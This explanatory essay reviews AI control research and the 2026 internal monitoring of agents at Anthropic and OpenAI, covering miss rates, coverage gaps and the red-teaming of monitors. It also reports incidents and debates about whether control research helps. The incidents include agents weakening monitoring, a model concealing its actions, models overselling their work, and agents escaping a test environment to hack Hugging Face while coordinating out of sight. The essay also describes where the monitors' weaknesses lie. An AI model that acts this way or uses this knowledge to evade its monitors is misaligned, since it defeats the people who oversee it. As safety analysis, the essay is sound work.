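By February, Anthropic employees were using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, producing data and other work. Anthropic reported that its monitor checked at least 10 percent of the model's code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with customer data and the monitor could not yet protect its privacy adequately. Monitoring did not cover every internal system that used the models, nor did it cover customers' use, where Anthropic depended on users and outside researchers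 to report sabotage.

The two reports measured coverage differently, and their figures could describe the same system, so it is hard to say whether coverage had risen or fallen since the pilot. The earlier report gave the share of Claude Code use that the monitoring programme covered, while the later one gave the minimum share of actions that the monitor checked.

This time Anthropic published detection rates, from four small tests. The last column below gives the highest miss rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence.

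| Material | Transcripts | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records of subtle attacks | 187 | 9% | 13% |
| Red-team records from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 0% | 8% |
| Red-team records from other outside researchers | 46 | 2% | 10% |
| Real records that people had edited to include an attack | 5 | 0% | 45% |

The last row is the closest to real work and has by far the least data. The people who edited those five records did not refine their attacks against the monitor, whereas a red team in a control game would have. The upper limits are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who had studied the defence.

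The tests covered only the flagging step. The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week, and software then removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. An AI control researcher read the summaries, along with about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic said it had run no end-to-end evaluation, so it had not measured how many attacks would get through all these steps to a person.

The company had not evaluated its response either. It expected its follow-up investigations to expose blatant misbehaviour, but said they might not reliably catch anything subtler. It had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably employees reported problems. Neither the monitors nor the employees had found anything in real use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe.

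In early 2026, Anthropic's overall case for safety still depended more on the model's apparent lack of any wish to do harm than on monitoring. Anthropic considered eight ways in which sabotage could lead to disaster and rated how much each safeguard helped. It rated monitoring and related measures as a moderate help in five cases and a weak one in three. It rated the model's apparent lack of harmful aims as a strong help in three cases and a moderate one in five.

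### What METR made of the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but the reviewers found significant problems in the reasoning behind several supporting claims. They accepted that the model's limited abilities, together with monitoring and security, would make ambitious harm very difficult, but thought Anthropic had not argued this rigorously enough. They were uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden bad aims from the company's assessment.

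One of METR's main objections was that Anthropic relied chiefly on a survey of 16 employees as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not work independently on difficult projects. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch new and worrying abilities. Capability matters for monitoring because Anthropic was counting on the model to make mistakes that a fairly simple monitor would notice.

METR also learned in private correspondence that one of Anthropic's sabotage tests had methodological problems. These had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at hiding its actions than it was, so METR was slightly less concerned about the model once they were corrected. But METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

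They added that they were more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no control game could have provided.

That spring, METR (2026) also reviewed the February report's separate section on the automation of research, then issued an updated review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make. It also ran a pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

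### A more capable model in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview. The company called the model significantly more capable than any earlier one, and employees used it more autonomously. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors were dangerous with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

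Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first let employees use the model. The most worrying behaviour from that early period appeared in complicated real work rather than in its tests. Anthropic changed the model's training in response.

Monitoring now covered most of the work that agents did for employees. Anthropic also tried a simple version of the test that a real deployment makes possible, planting records of attacks among genuine ones. It added five such records, which staff had produced in an earlier exercise, to one day's traffic. Four of them came through the later stages of filtering to the point where a researcher would see them. With only five attempts, the true rate could be as low as 34 percent, but the test did measure how often an attack would reach a person, which the February tests had not.

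A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitoring and got past it with modest effort, though METR (2026) concluded that this would be very hard for current models. Anthropic said that none of the new weaknesses was as severe as those it already knew about. That is only partly reassuring, because it means the company already knew of worse ones.

On 10 April, three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of a different system, which monitors models during training. Anthropic had red-teamed only one key component of that system. The correction did not affect the results for employees' agents, but those had a similar gap because nobody had yet run a full test with attacks designed to defeat every stage.

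In real use, the monitoring alerted researchers to several of Mythos Preview's most important dangerous actions, and to some cases of dishonesty that nobody else had noticed. It also flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither flag reached a researcher. By then researchers were reading about 50 records a week in full. As in February, Anthropic had not evaluated the investigations that followed.

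### A higher rating in August

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He was inclined to call the risk medium. None of these ratings corresponds to a published probability, so the direction of the change is more informative than the labels.

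The report also described an incident involving unmonitored agents. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. People discovered this after an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic said that its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of computers with access to such sensitive resources.

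The agents do not seem to have been trying to escape oversight. However, a misaligned model in their position would have had access to important systems with nobody watching, without first having to defeat a monitor. The incident was discovered because of an obvious accident, which a careful saboteur would have avoided.

Thezvi recounts another failure, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search the records it had kept. In April, Anthropic had acknowledged that its monitoring of employees' agents did not cover most evaluations.

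Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some of the company's fixes. The company extended monitoring to most other work by its advanced internal agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also paused some of the riskier parts of training for several weeks while it added safeguards, and kept a few paused until people could review them.

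Anthropic had become more cautious about internal use as well. It now held a formal review before giving employees a new model. One model, which it did not plan to release publicly, went first to parts of the company with better controls. Thezvi welcomed this but noted that the review was short and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He thought the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, when it could still prevent the greatest danger.

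### What OpenAI disclosed

In March 2026 OpenAI said that five months of monitoring had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. In October, according to Reuters, the company disclosed that two agents had weakened monitoring during routine coding tasks. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported new flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production safeguards, but METR has not checked the repairs.

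OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 a week probably isn't comparable, because it is the number of flags before any sorting, while OpenAI's is the number of alerts at a particular level of severity.

Comparing how well the two systems detect misbehaviour is even harder. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research group GovAI, concludes that neither company has published enough for outsiders to judge the overall effectiveness of its monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. Its test with five planted records partly answers this, though on a very small scale.

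OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 sessions, employees noticed the ten most blatant cases, and the monitor caught only those ten. The monitor would have a perfect score by this measure despite missing the other 90.

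### What the games had anticipated

Control researchers were right to judge a defence by its worst result rather than its average. Anthropic believed in April that its monitors would catch most kinds of misaligned behaviour by a coding agent, but it also wrote that detection could be very low if a model knew certain attacks. The company learned how large the difference was because people had searched for the strongest attack.

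False alarms were also a predictable problem. In the April report, Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of the real traffic they checked. If almost all of that traffic was harmless, the false alarm rate was also close to 1 percent, enough to produce far more alerts than people could read. Researchers who scored their defences on usefulness as well as safety had accounted for part of this problem, but fewer of them had included a reviewer who could read only a few dozen records a week.

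Employees also became less attentive, as nurses do when most alarms are false. Claude Code usually asked users to approve commands not on a list they had already accepted. In February Anthropic reported that this review seemed weak, probably because almost everything users saw was harmless and they had stopped being careful. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A developer that treated human approval as a dependable safeguard would have overestimated its protection.

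Researchers running the games and companies running monitors differed most in what they assumed the attacker knew. The researchers usually let the red team study the defence, whereas Anthropic wrote that its monitoring relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Anthropic removed details from its public report to keep them out of search results and the training data of future models.

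Anthropic argued that this was acceptable for Mythos Preview. When it asked that model and earlier ones to guess the monitoring's main weaknesses, they missed the most important ones. It therefore expected the gaps in coverage to act like a fixed reduction in the detection rate, with misbehaviour as likely to occur in the monitored part as outside it. That expectation would not hold for a model that knew where the gaps were.

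The models' answers are reasonable evidence, though they depend on the models being honest about what they know. Agents can also pick up knowledge from a company's code and documents, which they read as part of their work. Anthropic accepted that its protection would be weaker against a model that had somehow received detailed instructions from a human attacker or an earlier model. A control game with a well-informed red team is a way to find out how much weaker the protection would be.

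### What nobody had simulated

In the games, harm came from a model that was trying to cause it, but most of the serious behaviour that Anthropic reported came from a model trying to finish a difficult task. Mythos Preview sometimes took actions it should not have taken because they helped it to do this, and in rare cases an earlier version actively concealed what it had done. OpenAI's two agents weakened monitoring during routine coding. The games could have included accidents and excessive zeal, but their designers had little idea how common these would be or what they would look like, because agents with so much freedom did not exist in 2023.

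A defence against deliberate sabotage should also stop some of the damage that agents do without intending sabotage, but the two problems call for different responses. A company that caught a model carrying out a long-term plan against it would probably withdraw the model. If an agent deleted the wrong jobs, the company would usually restore them, adjust the training and carry on. Choosing a response is harder when the behaviour could be either, and the games gave developers no practice at this because the researchers always knew that an attack was under way.

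Many of the gaps in coverage came from how the companies worked. Researchers in 2023 could have guessed that some systems would escape monitoring, but not that an employee's exemption would combine with old instructions to leave a whole group of agents unmonitored. Anthropic had a similar failure with a separate safeguard, the filters that block help with biological weapons. The filters did not run on traffic from a company that supplied human feedback, because that traffic was labelled as internal use. The mistake lasted eleven months and affected 133 million exchanges. Such errors are unlikely to arise in a simulated workplace, where the people who build the tasks also connect the monitor and labels have little chance to go unchecked for a year.

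The defence also kept changing. Anthropic used at least four monitoring models in turn between the first uses of Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, and regularly adjusted later steps without measuring the effect on detection. The new models were generally better, but a test result could be out of date within months, which cannot happen within a single round of a control game.

### What an absence of severe alerts can show

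A serious act appears in a company's count of severe alerts only if the monitor covers it and flags it, the flag passes any filtering, and somebody recognises how serious the act was. If any of these steps fails, the count can stay at zero even though a serious act occurred.

Anthropic's February figures show how much difference the first two steps can make. Suppose that the monitor had only the minimum 10 percent chance of checking a harmful act, and a 91 percent chance of flagging an act that it checked. It would then flag about 9 percent of such acts. If the checks were independent, the chance of no flag at all after k acts would be

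(1 − 0.09)^k

If each harmful act independently has a 9 percent chance of being flagged, the chance that none is flagged is 39 percent for ten acts, 6 percent for 30, and less than one in 10,000 for 100. The real chance of a flag was higher than 9 percent, because the monitor also looked at earlier actions in the same session when it checked an action. However, the calculation ignores the steps after a flag and assumes that the harmful acts resemble the ones in the tests.

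A long period without severe alerts is therefore good evidence that a model is not committing frequent, obvious sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it is not committing a few acts of sabotage at well-chosen moments. Anthropic addressed the first case in February, when it said that a model with the abilities of Opus 4.6 would probably be caught if it attempted many actions that strongly suggested sabotage.

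The count also depends on how a company grades its alerts. An agent that weakens monitoring while fixing a program might do so by mistake, for convenience or to prepare for something worse, and its recorded actions may look the same in each case. If reviewers choose the innocent explanation, as they usually should, they will not grade the alert at the highest level. OpenAI's count of zero would be easier to interpret if the company also published how many staged attacks its reviewers received and how many they graded as severe.

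## Was it worth doing this research before anything was deployed?

The early games left out problems that later affected developers' monitors. Researchers would have had better data if they had waited for real monitors to study, but every developer would then have had to build its first defence without any tested ideas.

### The case for an early start

A company can't set up a defence on the day it discovers it needs one. Redwood Research gave an example in which a company needs three months to set up its control measures and 30 years of ordinary research to make all earlier work obsolete. If AI made research 30 times faster, the 30 years would shrink to one, and set-up would take a fifth of the total time. If AI made research 3,000 times faster, the research would take less than four days, but set-up would still take three months.

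Redwood used these numbers to argue that companies would gain little by rushing to build more powerful models. Based on these numbers, preparation also seems to become more valuable as AI speeds up research, unless AI can shorten the set-up too.

Redwood also preferred techniques that needed no scientific breakthrough because more ambitious research might produce nothing usable within ten years. Even if that research succeeded, a company would probably want to keep the simpler techniques as a second line of defence.

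Simulations also let a red team beat a defence many times, with only some time and computing lost. Inside a company, a single defeat might lead to sabotaged research or a stolen model.

Researchers assumed the worst about a model's intentions, so they could begin while people still disagreed about whether models would scheme. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buck Shlegeris said he would be surprised if the evidence brought the chance of scheming below 5 percent before models became dangerous. He thought companies might deploy such models anyway, for example because a less careful competitor was close behind. He said many people wanted to measure the risk but had no plan for what to do if the answer was "maybe".

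Shlegeris also said that testing a technique beforehand could change what a company agrees to. If an industry body asked companies to sign up to a list of control measures, a company's representative would ask colleagues whether they could comply, and they would be more likely to say yes if one of them already knew how. He thought ten well-placed employees might be enough to run a team that checked agents' actions for signs of an escape attempt. He suggested that even a company with little interest in safety research might adopt methods that others had established.

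He preferred research that any company could use, because several developers were within months of one another and nobody knew which would need the defence first. Research done outside the companies has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on any one company's secrets.

Control will probably take more of companies' resources in future. Redwood guessed that it might take about 10 percent of a company's resources once AI had doubled the speed of the company's work, though it added that nobody could estimate this well before trying. Practising on GPT-4 would take fewer resources, because that model was too weak to plan anything sneaky.

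These are good reasons for some people to have started early, but they don't show how many should have. A score from a game with GPT-4 is almost no evidence about a current model. The early work is more likely to be useful for its testing method and for the people who learned to use it.

### Does the main danger lie elsewhere?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the field's choice of problem. He thought 2 to 20 percent was a sensible estimate of the chance that the first very useful AIs would scheme successfully. But he expected most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

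In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an early AI to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the answer without building the superintelligence, so it accepts the answer and goes ahead. The AI hasn't schemed, and the company might even have checked it for scheming and correctly found none.

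Wentworth added that control researchers don't expect their methods to work on a superintelligence. Redwood had written that control would eventually fail for sufficiently powerful models, and that companies should hold off building those models while weaker ones could do the important work.

Shlegeris replied in the comments that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20 percent of safety research effort. He thought it clearly worthwhile to stop an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, though the field had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes because that was technically simpler. He acknowledged that he had not justified a numerical estimate in detail.

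Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had not really answered each other. He expected early scheming to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, Shlegeris expected the opposite, and they had not debated it.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay tried to quantify the disagreement. The commenter supposed that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the early AIs and a 1 percent chance of surviving superintelligence, and that spending a billion dollars on either problem roughly doubles the odds of surviving it.

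| Extra spending | Survive early AIs | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions of dollars, so the model was not really a case against control. But in the model, alignment spending adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control spending does. If the same amount of money doubles the odds in either area, it always does more good where the risk is greater, which is close to Wentworth's point.

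Control researchers would dispute the assumption that money is equally effective on both problems. Redwood thought that control was a much more tractable way than alignment research to reduce the risk from scheming models over the following eight years. If a billion dollars of alignment research raised the chance of surviving superintelligence only from 1 percent to about 1.06 percent, spending the money on control would be equally good. The answer therefore depends on how hard and how dangerous each problem is, and nobody has measured either.

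Later experience supports Wentworth's description of ordinary failures. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Anthropic's monitors had also mostly caught models trying too hard to complete a task. However, the most frequent failures may not be the most dangerous, and this record would not include a model that schemed successfully.

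Some commenters also worried that companies would use well-controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on safety. One defender of control answered that this would count against almost any plan that doesn't include a pause in AI development, and that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". That is a fair reply to anyone who expected control to be sufficient, but it doesn't resolve the worry, because a technique that makes a dangerous model safer to use also gives a company more reason to use it.

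### Could control hide the warning signs?

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit criticised AI control more directly, though he called his argument "mostly a guess" about what would happen. He argued that control makes little difference if alignment goes well and, if it goes badly, mainly stops the sort of AI that the rest of society could have stopped anyway. The public would then never see a moderately serious accident, or "warning shot", which might have persuaded governments and companies to act before a much more capable AI appeared.

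Kulveit expected a company that caught its own model misbehaving to say little about it, perhaps only that its safety systems had worked as designed, because fully disclosing how bad the attempt was could threaten the company's survival. He pointed out that aviation became safer partly because fatal accidents forced governments to regulate, even where people in the industry already knew about the problem.

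He also compared control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. If the dam makes people feel safe enough to build beside the river, a large flood could do more damage than it would have without the dam.

A defender of control research replied beneath the essay that looking for bad behaviour should produce more evidence of danger than not looking. The defender argued that most of the worrying strategies, such as sabotaging research or running an unmonitored copy of the model on the company's own computers, would be invisible from outside, so if the company didn't catch them, nobody would. An escape was the only case that might provoke a stronger reaction if it were allowed to grow, but the defender doubted that an AI would cause obvious damage before it had a good chance of taking over.

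Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. He did not expect a company's safety team to get a model shut down after catching it misbehaving, but he thought trouble "in the wild" would be much harder to ignore. He thought AIs would make mistakes when they tried to hide, and he preferred that less capable AIs make them in public. Another commenter thought it was wrong to let people walk into a medium-sized disaster so that they would learn from it. Kulveit said he was not suggesting anyone deliberately create warning shots.

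Sixteen months after the essay, there was something close to a warning shot. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI models in an internal test broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's employees did not know for several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

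Senators from both parties responded by demanding information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). An advocacy group sued the company, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. But senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The industry put much of its immediate effort into a different argument, with dozens of companies defending open models, which anyone can download, against a possible ban.

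The hack counts against the defender's expectation that there would be no public accidents until it was too late. It also supports Kulveit's view that people outside a company respond more strongly to harm they can see. It gives weaker support to his conclusion that control makes matters worse. OpenAI didn't notice the attack for days, and a monitor that caught it sooner would have protected Hugging Face and still produced evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

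Whether the public would have seen that evidence depends on disclosure. A rule requiring companies to report serious attempts, including those they stopped, would address much of Kulveit's concern without letting the attempts succeed. Control research had also trained people who could help investigate accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the first control paper, co-wrote METR's investigation with two other people.

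### Reassurance from a defence nobody has installed

Early control research could also have done harm by making people feel safer than they were. A reader who learns that a defence stopped 92 percent of attacks in a game may think AI companies have such a defence, although none had described one in 2023.

A small calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose that attacks succeed 80 percent of the time against an unprotected model and 8 percent of the time against a protected one, and that a company has a one in four chance of installing the protection. Before anyone knows what the company will do, an attack's chance of success is

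0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 80% = 62%

Even if researchers improved the defence until only 1 percent of attacks succeeded against it, the overall figure would fall only to about 60 percent. Raising the chance that the defence is installed to one in two, without improving it, would lower the figure to 44 percent. When few companies have adopted a defence, persuading another to do so can be worth more than improving the defence's score.

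The researchers' own statements should have discouraged anyone from treating a win in an invented workplace as proof that a real one was safe. Redwood defined a control evaluation as a test of a company's actual models under the safety plan it intended to use. Redwood also thought that if such an evaluation estimated less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, the real chance was probably more like 5 to 20 percent, because the evaluation itself might be faulty. That correction applied to a careful test of a real deployment, so a company with no defence would need a much larger correction.

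Redwood objected to calling a system "aligned" when it was safe and useful only under supervision, because people who called it that might stop supervising it. Developers have also given warnings. Anthropic, for example, said it had not tested its monitoring from end to end.

Only people who read the documents see such warnings, but a company can feel reassured just by knowing that techniques exist. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that Meta seemed relaxed about misalignment partly because it assumed it would do "the obvious things to prevent it". A few months later, the Future of Life Institute could find no control plan or safeguards at Meta. Wiblin was paraphrasing the company, and the Institute had only public material, so this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the assumption delayed action.

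Shlegeris did not think knowing what to do was enough. He said researchers could now list about 40 measures, none of which seemed very hard, that would probably remove much of the danger from AIs able to replace AI researchers. But over the same five years, he had become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies would have the time or desire to carry out.

### How much did developers take from the research?

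An early start is easier to justify if developers used the results. People in the field believe they did. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a two-day conference with 200 participants that Redwood Research co-hosted, describes control as something leading AI companies are "actively putting into practice". Redwood also states on its blog that AI companies and other researchers have built on its work, and names papers by Benton and colleagues and by Mathew and colleagues. These claims come from people with an interest in the answer, so it helps to check them against what the developers did.

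The clearest sign that this research influenced a written policy is that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the field's term "control evaluations". The Future of Life Institute could find no safeguards in place at the company that summer, so this is evidence that the research had influenced the company's policy, but not yet its defences.

The evidence of practical use is better at Anthropic. By February 2026 the company was testing its monitor on red-team records from the UK AI Security Institute, and an AI control researcher was reading the monitor's alerts. The institute is one of the organisations where Shlegeris said people were working on control. Redwood Research reports that one of its employees and one from METR spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, a working defence rather than a simulated one. The repairs that OpenAI says it made afterwards are probably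 the most direct practical effect on record.

Redwood also says it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that it worked with the UK institute on a sketch of a safety case based on control. The companies probably find its advice useful, but it isn't public which advice they followed.

Other evidence shows only that the research came before the companies' accounts of their monitoring. Anthropic first described its monitoring of employees' agents 22 months after the first control paper, and OpenAI published a detailed account of its own system in March 2026, according to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. The companies could have come up with the same idea without the research. Their security teams already watched for intruders and dishonest employees, and Redwood had modelled its approach on that kind of work. Coding agents were also becoming more capable and more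 likely to do expensive damage by accident, which would have been a reason to watch them even if nobody had worried about scheming.

For the same reason, similar wording is weak evidence. The safeguards OpenAI suggested in its framework would be familiar to a control researcher, but also to anyone who had worked in computer security. One reader of Kulveit's essay thought a 2025 OpenAI post announced a plan to keep using misaligned models under control measures, but admitted that most people would think the passage was about human misuse.

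Public sources don't show who first proposed monitoring at either company, what persuaded managers to pay for it, or whether an incident or a regulator had more influence than any paper. Shlegeris said in 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI had people working on control research. Those people could plausibly have brought the field's ideas into the companies, but the companies may also have hired them because they already planned to monitor their agents. A dated internal proposal that cited the research, or an account from the managers who approved the monitors, would be much stronger evidence than the order of publication.

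To judge how much the early games helped, we would have to estimate how long companies would have taken to build the same defences without them. If their security teams were about to build monitors anyway, the games may have saved them a few months of trial and error. The gain would be larger if the games led a company to test its monitor against a determined attacker, since ordinary use would not have revealed how many attacks the monitor missed.
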